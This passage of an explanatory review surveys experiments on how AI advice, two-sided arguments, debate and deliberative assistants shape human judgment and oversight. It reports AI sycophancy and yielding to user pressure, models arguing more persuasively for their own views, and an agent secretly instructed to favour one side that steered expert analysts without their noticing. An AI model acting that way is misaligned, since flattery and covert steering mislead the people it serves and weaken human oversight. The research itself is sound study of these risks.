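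Gelman's warning applies here too, since the direct comparison between the two displays was not significant. The recommendation also appeared only after all the information, when many clinicians had already answered. Clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one after seeing a correct recommendation in just 15 of 408 decisions, so the advice itself probably explains only part of the benefit. One emergency doctor said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when it was wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". The information display was not designed to do this, as it summarised the patient's condition without arguing against the clinician's first idea.

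The evidence-only tool in the puzzle experiment had a similar limitation. It let people explore the evidence and the uncertainty around a theme, but it did not present a written argument for each side. A well-written argument can itself be persuasive, so the small shift in this group doesn't show that software that argues would leave people's thresholds unchanged. Experiments with written arguments on both sides are needed to test that.

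### Why the threshold may matter for oversight

Benk and Miller still think the shift matters, because many organisations rely on people to catch an AI's mistakes. They draw on *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, in which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight works only if people detect errors reliably. This depends on how well people can recognise an error and how much evidence they need before they report one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that Miller co-wrote, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly describe overseers as collecting clues until they have enough evidence to intervene.

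On this view, a reviewer's threshold is part of the safeguard. A police force that knows how its analysts judge matches can estimate how many innocent people they will wrongly flag. If new software makes the analysts accept weaker evidence, the estimate will be too low, and a check on overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. The drift between the two halves of the experiment adds to the concern. If recommendations are a "moving anchor", as Benk and Miller describe them, a test of reviewers in their first week might not predict how they behave later.

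However, the link to oversight is less direct than this suggests, because Langer and colleagues are concerned with detecting the AI's errors, while the puzzles involved detecting a theme. A person who says yes more readily is more likely to accept the AI's false matches, but also more likely to catch real matches that the AI has missed. Whether the shift weakens oversight depends on which of these errors the reviewer is there to prevent. Benk and Miller's argument is strongest for work like Laura's, where a false match can seriously harm someone.

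Even there, remedies other than withholding recommendations are possible. In 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was partly because they used different thresholds, and radiologists were later told to go through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. Analysts who use an AI's recommendations could do the same, taking a slower second look only at the matches they flagged.

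## Arguments on both sides in fact-checking and debate experiments

Fact-checking is a convenient test for software that argues both sides because researchers know which claims are true and can count how often people judge correctly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool others, so they were hard to judge unaided.

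One group of 16 people saw only the claims. Another group also saw ten relevant passages that a search program had found in Wikipedia. A third read a short explanation in which ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, used those passages to argue that the claim was true or that it was false. A fourth saw both the passages and this explanation. The last group read two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one for the claim and one against it, with no overall verdict.

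ChatGPT's one-sided explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were correct on those claims and on the ones ChatGPT got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One-sided explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
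| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People given a one-sided explanation accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong answers and did worse on those claims than people with no help. Compared with the one-sided explanation, arguments on both sides raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on the claims it got right, both statistically significant differences. At these rates, two-sided arguments lead to more correct answers only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right more often than that, so people who saw both arguments were correct on about 69% of all claims, compared with 74% for those given the one-sided explanation and 73% for those given the passages.

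Most people who explained their decisions said they had compared how convincing the two arguments were, or had noticed that both led to the same answer. One false claim was about the sale of the "only" original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*. ChatGPT's argument for the claim acknowledged that there was more than one sled, which revealed that the claim was false. Other false arguments were harder to spot. Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated the wrong rank as a fact from Wikipedia, and some people believed it.

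### Keeping the verdict and adding the other side

The two-sided group in this experiment differed from the one-sided group in two ways, because it saw an opposing argument and did not see the verdict. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) kept the verdict and varied only the arguments in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked people who had finished high school to judge a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong.

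| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

People who read arguments both for and against an answer accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Both groups called 57% of all answers correct, compared with 66% among people who read only the supporting argument. This suggests that a one-sided argument leads people to accept answers on less evidence, and that adding the other side may prevent this.

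The evidence is weak, however, because Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these differences and each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgments. The fall from 58% to 47% is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

A larger experiment found less benefit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the language model was right most of the time but not always, and they could question it before answering. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This group answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who accepted all of the model's original answers would have scored 75%.

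The arguments did make people more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this analysis. People who read the arguments were also slightly worse at judging how sure to be, with an average Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. A person who has read a good case for each answer may know that the question is disputed but be no better at answering it.

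### Debates between two models

In these experiments, neither argument had to include a rebuttal of the other. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their proposal relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

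*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success with debate. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, choosing between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the whole story and quote from it. Software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

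Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time with no help. They were right 78% of the time when they could question a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. In separate tests with AI judges, the models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. These judges also reached more accurate verdicts with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate ones with more persuasive single advisers.

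The experiment suited debate well. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous, so the story always contained enough information to determine the answer. The debaters also gave judges information they could not otherwise get. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept the best 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

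Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims closer to ordinary disagreements. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o either argued both sides with references or acted as a single adviser that was wrong about half the time. Judges could ask questions in both formats.

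| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both people with mainstream views and sceptics, so prior beliefs made little difference to how much people gained from it. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a benefit of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after a single adviser. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance. The difference between debate and the adviser is larger for people with mainstream views mainly because the adviser made them less accurate.

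Wrong advice especially harmed people who had started with the right answer. When the adviser argued against them, only 49% of their final answers were still correct. The debate format protected people by supplying a rebuttal.

The value of this protection depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The detailed results imply that people finished with the right answer about 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would match the 70% accuracy of debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Above that rate, debate would lead to more mistakes than it prevented. This is a rough estimate, but it fits the results from Si and colleagues, where two-sided arguments also led to more mistakes than they prevented because ChatGPT was usually right.

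Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar improvement from debate with a stronger model in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested 507 people in five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase, but fell slightly from 51.3% to 48.8% after advice from a single adviser.

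People could score 50% by guessing, and with only about 100 people in each experiment, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from chance. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the group with an adviser, so it had more wrong answers to correct. The results are better evidence that debate can weaken false beliefs than that it leaves people well informed.

Combining several people's judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled the answers of small groups, giving more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other people did not add a significant gain. An organisation using two-sided arguments for important decisions might therefore do better to have several people read them separately and vote than to hold a meeting.

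### Do people follow the evidence?

Evidence traces are useful only if people open the sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this with 208 people. Each person saw eight claims with an AI system's verdict and how certain it was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. They then chose between using the verdict and asking for more research.

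People opened the evidence far more often than earlier work would suggest. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed at least one outside link only 22–28% of the time, and about 7% in a study of health questions. Having the documents in the same window probably made a large difference, because people could read them without leaving the task. The conditions also favoured opening the evidence, since people had up to five minutes per claim and little else to do.

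Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those with one. Yet explanations did not make people significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Overall, people used the system's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

These figures show that people could partly tell good advice from bad, but not how much the documents helped, because every group had them. Rejecting the verdict was also easy because people only had to ask for more research, whereas a doctor with a patient waiting may have to choose.

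People who open a source may still misjudge it. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources to avoid influencing participants, and told them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still looked for clues to its quality, and took statistics as a sign of credibility without knowing where the numbers came from. Citing a precise figure from a poor study could therefore make an argument seem more credible than it should.

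Looking for evidence themselves may not help people either. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants research a language model's answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This may be because people who already expect an answer to be right search for pages that agree with it, and on most subjects they can find some.

A genuine source can also fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, the passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, but ChatGPT's verdict was wrong on about 20% of those claims. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then gave a town in Massachusetts as his place of death and a cemetery in the Bronx as his burial place.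 Several people noticed contradictions like this without needing to open the passages. ChatGPT's 2023 error rate is weak evidence about current models, but the example shows why a system should link each step of an argument to the exact passage behind it, since a correct link to a whole article would not have exposed the mistake.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment in which people checked AI-generated answers against a document. People with a tool that found short, relevant passages were as accurate as people with the full document, and faster. People who instead read an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

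### When the better argument wins

Two-sided argument is most likely to help when the truth gives one side an advantage that the reader can see, as it did in the science-fiction debates. A debater defending the wrong answer had to explain away passages of the story, and its opponent could quote those passages with a mark showing that they were real. If the reader cannot check the facts, the false side can invent evidence, as ChatGPT in effect did with the baseball manager's ranking.

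The reader also has to check the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied AI judges on programming and logic problems, where one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a set of claims to verify. Judges that only summarised the criticism gained nothing. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism provided most of the benefit without them. People may respond differently from AI judges, but a short, well-chosen objection may be more useful to a busy doctor than a long exchange.

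People may not need to see the opposing argument when they can check the reasoning themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who saw a language model's explanation of its answer got 72.5% of questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. They also avoided 47.5% of the model's mistakes, more than people given any of the other three kinds of support. LSAT questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, so readers could check each step of the explanation against the question, whereas checking a claim about Neptune's moons requires a source.

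All of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, but many of the choices that decision-support systems deal with have none. The pregnant woman with the caesarean scar can find out from the surgeon's note whether the scar is vertical, but she can't look up whether a quicker recovery matters more to her than avoiding a long labour. Two-sided arguments may still help her see what is at stake, but these experiments can't show how well.

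### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as if they had similar support when the evidence strongly favours one. Software that always produces one argument for and one against is prone to this, because a language model can write a fluent paragraph for almost any position. A patient asking whether a vaccine causes a disease might see a summary of large trials beside an equally long summary of a few anecdotes.

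The closest measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy from 87% to 73% in the fact-checking experiment, among claims where ChatGPT's verdict was right. Some of this fall probably came from losing the verdict, since people who read passages without a verdict scored 79%. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, where everyone saw the verdict, people accepted right answers six percentage points less often with arguments on both sides than with only the supporting argument. Neither experiment isolates false balance, but both suggest that arguments against a right answer can persuade some people to reject it. Judges with mainstream views also switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 8.6% of the COVID-19 debates, although this happened much more often with a single adviser, in 22.9% of sessions.

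A debate can also favor one side even when both get equal space. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories and found that the order and wording of the arguments affected the verdicts. When the true side spoke first, 63% of judges were correct, compared with 41% when it spoke second. Randomizing the order, as in the planned Judicial AI experiment, balances the order effect only across many cases, because each person still sees the arguments in one order.

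*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. This helps the reader when those beliefs are true, as the weak case for the *Citizen Kane* claim did. But when they are false, the reader sees a strong argument for the wrong answer and a weak one for the right answer. The stronger argument then has the effect of a recommendation, even though the reader sees no explicit recommendation to be suspicious of.

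Designers can try to make the two arguments equally strong, but this hides how unequal the evidence is. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to stick to a consistent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. This instruction produces a proper debate, but it also removes a clue that people in the earlier experiment had used to find the truth. However, a model that argues the better-supported side more convincingly is already steering the reader towards an answer.

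The software could reduce this conflict by showing the strength of the evidence separately from the argument. It could state how many people took part and whether the trials agreed next to the summary of vaccine trials, and note next to the anecdotes that no trial supported them. The patient would then have a reason to discount the weaker side, however well the model had written it. But someone has to decide which facts to display, and a sufficiently lopsided display would point to a conclusion almost as plainly as a verdict.

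## Assistants that respond to the user's own reasoning

Software that argues both sides usually shows everyone the same arguments, whatever they already think. Another approach is to ask for the person's view first and respond to it. If an obstetrician writes that a patient needs a caesarean because of her vertical scar, an assistant could ask how the obstetrician knows the scar is vertical, or raise something the obstetrician left out. People who have already formed a view can't just adopt the first answer they see, and the assistant can concentrate on the points in dispute. However, people may defend a view more stubbornly once they have stated it, and an assistant that knows the view may simply agree with it.

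### Discussing one factor at a time

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often agree with part of an AI's reasoning but can only accept or reject its recommendation as a whole. The paper presents Deliberative AI, which lets people discuss each factor in a decision separately, and tests it on graduate admissions. Participants saw an applicant's grades, test scores and other details, and estimated the applicant's chance of being admitted to an American university.

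1. The person sets a slider for each factor to show how much it raises or lowers the applicant's chance. The sliders add up to an overall estimate.
2. The AI's figures appear beside the person's. They come from a statistical model that has not seen the person's view.
3. The system points out where the two sides differ most and invites the person to justify their figure or question the AI's. A language model conducts the conversation using facts from the statistical model and its data, such as how the applicant's grades compare with everyone else's.
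4. Either side can update. The person moves a slider, and the AI's figure changes according to a formula.

new AI figure = [(1 − U) × AI's figure + S × person's figure] ÷ (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. The language model sets S by scoring the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence. Suppose the AI's figure for an applicant's grades is +13 points and the person's is −5. If U is 0.3 and S is 0.7, the AI changes its figure to +4, halfway between the two. If S is 0.35 instead, the AI changes its figure to +7.

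Any argument that scores above zero therefore moves the AI's position towards the person's, and no argument can move it away. Someone who kept making weak arguments could in principle bring the AI to agree with them. Ma and colleagues ask who would be accountable if the AI started with the right answer and a person persuaded it to accept the wrong one.

In the experiment, 153 people who had been admitted to American graduate programmes each judged four applicants. One group worked alone. A second group made a prediction, then saw the AI's recommendation and how much each factor contributed to it. The third group used Deliberative AI. The researchers deliberately chose difficult applicants, for whom the AI was right only about half the time.

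| | Recommendation with explanation | Deliberative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52% | 60% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Went against the AI when it was right | 29% | 32% |
| Median weight of advice | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Average trust in the AI, out of 7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for rejecting correct advice. Deliberative AI therefore reduced overreliance without clearly increasing underreliance. However, people who used it were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone.

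Both groups with AI made their own prediction first, so that step can't explain the difference between them. The cause could be the discussion, the sliders for each factor, or the extra statistics that only Deliberative AI provided. The discussion helped some people notice a flaw in the model, which added 11 points for applicants from the United States and deducted 4 for applicants from Asia. Of the 48 people who used Deliberative AI, 15 identified biases in its opinions.

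At the rates in the table, Deliberative AI would lead to more correct decisions than the recommendation if the AI was right less than about 86% of the time. This estimate is rough because people may behave differently with easier applicants. The model was right about 80% of the time on applicants in general. At that accuracy, Deliberative AI would lead to about one more correct decision in a hundred and take seven times as long. Ma and colleagues recommend the method only for difficult, important cases. In a pilot with eight or ten applicants, people lost interest after three or four and moved the sliders without discussing anything.

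### Adding to the user's own reasons

ExtendAI asks people to write down a plan and their reasons for it, then returns the text with its comments inserted in bold. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared it with RecommendAI, which recommended specific investments at the press of a button. They instructed ExtendAI to point out gaps in people's reasoning and avoid specific recommendations. Both assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

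The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, chose among 31 funds for an imaginary, cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio. They built a portfolio without help, then revised it once with each assistant, in random order.

| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries added to the portfolio | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
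| Average score for mental effort | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Found the assistant helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Gained new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Felt the assistant interfered with their decision-making | 19% | 24% |
| Felt confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |

People using ExtendAI also spread their money more evenly across countries, while those using RecommendAI spread it slightly more evenly across industries. These are small differences in a small study, and Reicherts and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance. The researchers suggest that the fall from 86% confident to 43% satisfied may reflect overreliance on RecommendAI. But people rated their satisfaction after seeing returns based on invented prices, so a disappointing result did not necessarily mean they had decided badly.

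In interviews, some participants said ExtendAI's comments were easier to check because they referred to a plan the participants already understood. One participant had planned to buy only one of two biotechnology funds until ExtendAI pointed out that the funds had different focuses, so holding both would spread the risk. Others wanted new ideas and complained that ExtendAI was "stuck in my way of doing things". RecommendAI was better at suggesting funds that participants had not considered, but one participant admitted following it without much thought. Overall, 11 people preferred RecommendAI and 10 preferred ExtendAI.

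### A devil's advocate in group decisions

Groups can rely on AI even more than individuals do, partly because members want to avoid conflict. A traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but people can find the role uncomfortable. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a language model.

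In the experiment, 350 people in 120 groups, usually of three, predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first made a prediction alone, then saw a separate AI model's prediction, discussed the case with the group, and answered again. The majority's answer became the group's decision. In some groups the devil's advocate argued against the AI's prediction, and in others against the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the conversation and replied to people who defended the view it opposed. A control group had no devil's advocate.

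Only the version that joined the conversation and argued against the AI made groups significantly more accurate than the control group. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly 7 percentage points on a case that half the groups get right. This result barely reached statistical significance, and it was one of four comparisons with the control group, so it needs repeating. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the language model's arguments may not have been persuasive enough, or that challenging people's own views made them less willing to talk.

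The devil's advocate also did not reliably improve decisions about the defendants the AI was most often wrong about. The researchers had trained the AI without data on Black defendants with few previous crimes, and it was right about only 37.5% of these defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others. The devil's advocate had access to the AI's prediction but not to information about how the AI was trained, so it couldn't explain why these predictions deserved particular suspicion.

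A devil's advocate objects whether its target is right or wrong, so the fact that it objects is not evidence of a mistake. The AI in this experiment was right about only 56% of the defendants, so objecting to all of its predictions was often justified. With a more accurate AI, more of the objections would be to correct answers, and groups would have to be good at dismissing them. Some participants ignored the devil's advocate because it repeated itself.

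### Does stating a view first entrench it?

Stating a view does not by itself seem to make people stubborn. The pathologists described earlier made their own estimates first, yet moved about halfway towards the AI's. So did people in the admissions experiment who made a prediction before seeing a recommendation.

People who used Deliberative AI barely changed their views, and at least a quarter did not change them at all. Setting out their reasons for each factor may have made them more attached to their views. Alternatively, the discussion may have given them good grounds to doubt the AI, since they questioned or doubted it in about a third of the conversations. The second explanation fits better with the finding that they rejected correct advice about as often as the other group did, but the experiment was too small to rule out the first.

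ExtendAI's users showed clearer signs of entrenchment. People who were still making up their minds said its comments helped, but some with a detailed plan stuck to it. One investor admitted that someone with a strong belief will treat contrary feedback as "noise". With RecommendAI, some people instead built their decision around its suggestions before thinking for themselves. A sensible compromise may be for the assistant to ask people for a provisional view and their main reasons for it before they have put much effort into defending it.

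### When the assistant agrees too readily

An assistant that knows what someone thinks can also be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Several investors felt that ExtendAI mostly confirmed their plans, and one worried that this would make them overconfident. The investors also contributed to the problem, as one recalled looking for sentences that supported their strategy.

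Newer models still have this tendency. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on three sets of questions where an assistant that ignored the user's opinion would agree with it about half the time. Without special instructions, the model agreed 72–80% of the time. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the model ended up with the correct answer on 60% of questions, compared with 82% when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. The model did about equally well on ordinary questions with and without that instruction, so the difference came from giving in to pressure, not from a lack of knowledge.

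Whether an assistant challenges a user's reasoning also depends on the model. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models instructions from managers that rested on flawed assumptions. Some challenged the assumptions, while others went along with them.

Sycophancy can affect what people decide to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on personal conflicts. Participants who received replies affirming their behaviour became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who received less flattering replies. But the experiments compared one kind of AI reply with another, so they do not show whether people would have decided better without AI.

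*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) made that comparison with about 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much to invest, how much money to give a stranger, and how much tax someone owes. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to an AI for a few minutes before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, raising 63% more points for people's initial leaning than against it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% expected such conversations to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

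The conversations instead brought their choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the facts and opposing points the AI still mentioned, and partly discounted its flattery. When they told the AI to be more supportive, people's choices converged less but still ended up no further apart than without AI.

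This is good evidence that a somewhat sycophantic assistant can be better than none. The evidence is weaker for choices without a correct answer, because moving towards other people's choices is not necessarily an improvement. The experiment also can't show whether stating a view entrenches it, since everyone stated a leaning, including those who never talked to the AI. Choosing between two options takes far less commitment than writing out a plan for ExtendAI.

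User ratings are a poor guide to how much an assistant should disagree. When 200 people discussed policy questions with the assistants that Naveed and Fain had tested, they rated the one that prioritised accuracy as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. People also trusted Deliberative AI less than the system that led to worse decisions, and the groups with the most effective devil's advocate rated their own performance lowest. A company that adjusted its assistant to please users might remove the disagreement that made it useful. Users may want only so much flattery, though, as people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain also could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone, so a warmer assistant might disagree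 without losing approval.

Designers can also have the AI analyse the case before it sees the person's view, as Deliberative AI does and ExtendAI does not. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions for a diagnostic assistant that first asks doctors whether they want to share their own assessment. If they decline, it analyses the case independently and then invites discussion. A doctor could write down a diagnosis, keep it private, and compare it with the AI's analysis afterwards. This would keep the two judgments independent, but the assistant's first response could not address the doctor's reasoning. That response would also be a ranked list of diagnoses, so the doctor would again be responding to a recommendation.

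## A trial in which an AI agent argued honestly for one side

An AI agent can carry out a long task by itself, such as analysing an organisation's data, and makes many smaller choices along the way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The three researchers tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026. They gave 50 professional analysts an agent with hidden instructions to favour one side of each decision and argue for it honestly.

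The analysts specialised in causal inference, which means using data to work out what effect something had. They spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a question about a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advice service that farms could choose to join, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. The board's threshold for extending it was a productivity rise of about 3–4%. Each analyst had to estimate the service's effect and recommend what to do. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions this involved and the two defensible options for each.

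| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | crop yield per hectare | yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | compare productivity levels, adjusting for other differences | compare how much each group's productivity changed |
| Which farms to assess | all members | only farms that joined |
| How to weight farms | equally | by how much they produce |
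| What to recommend | extend the service | close it |

The first four decisions can determine the fifth, even though they sound technical. Suppose farms with an adviser grew 5% more per hectare but also spent more, so their yield per dollar rose by only 2%. An analyst would recommend extending the service if they measured yield per hectare, but closing it if they measured yield per dollar.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

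### Measuring influence when neither answer is wrong

Because both options were defensible, the researchers could not count how often people accepted wrong advice, and counting agreement alone would have been too crude. The coin flip solves this problem. Since chance decides what the agent favours, the analysts whose agent favours yield per hectare should, on average, have the same preferences as those whose agent favours yield per dollar. If the agent has no influence, both groups will choose yield per hectare about equally often. The researchers therefore calculated:

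effect = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

On the four decisions about method, analysts chose the option the agent argued for 86% of the time. About 86% chose A when the agent argued for A, and about 14% chose A when it argued for B, so switching the agent's side changed the share choosing A by about 72 percentage points.

If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined the outcome of 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent argued for. The agent happened to favour that choice in half of those cases, which adds 14 points to the 72 and gives the 86% agreement.

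Despite this large effect, the analysts may have decided well, since someone with no strong preference between two good methods may sensibly accept a suggestion. All 50 analysts worked with an agent, so the trial can't show whether a human colleague who argued for one side would have had as much influence.

### From small choices to the recommendation

The side the agent argued for had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). This effect is less certain than the one on the four decisions about method because each analyst made only one recommendation. By then, the analysts also had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which probably left the agent less to argue about.

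The researchers also checked whether the agent led people to contradict their own estimates, for example by extending a service that had fallen short of the threshold. The estimated effect was 23 points, but this could also be due to chance.

These uncertain results are not very reassuring, because the agent could influence the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with only about three analysts for each, so the prediction may be less accurate for other people. But it makes sense that an agent that influences how analysts measure a benefit will also influence whether the benefit looks large enough.

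KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and that on 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent did not deceive anyone. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

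When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. The comparable effect across all decisions about method was 72 points, so the agent seems to have had less influence on people who already had a view, though still a great deal.

The difference between the two figures is uncertain, however. The analysts spoke first on at most 23% of the decisions, or about 46, and those who did may have had unusually firm views. An assistant that asks everyone for their view first would also collect many weaker views, which people might give up more easily.

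IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people. With only 50 analysts, the trial could have missed moderate differences between them, but experience did not strongly protect them from the agent's influence.

### Explanations that left out the agent

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The recommendation felt more their own than the agent's to 52% of them. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its position. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as the rest.

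The analysts could have given these answers even if they had noticed the agent's influence. People who justify a method usually give reasons for it without saying who suggested them, and an analyst who found the agent's argument convincing could honestly adopt it. Nearly half of the analysts also did not claim the recommendation as mainly their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along".

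An older experiment on anchoring offers clearer evidence that experts can misjudge what influenced them. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices influenced their valuations as much as they influenced students'. The students admitted the prices had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and insisted they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

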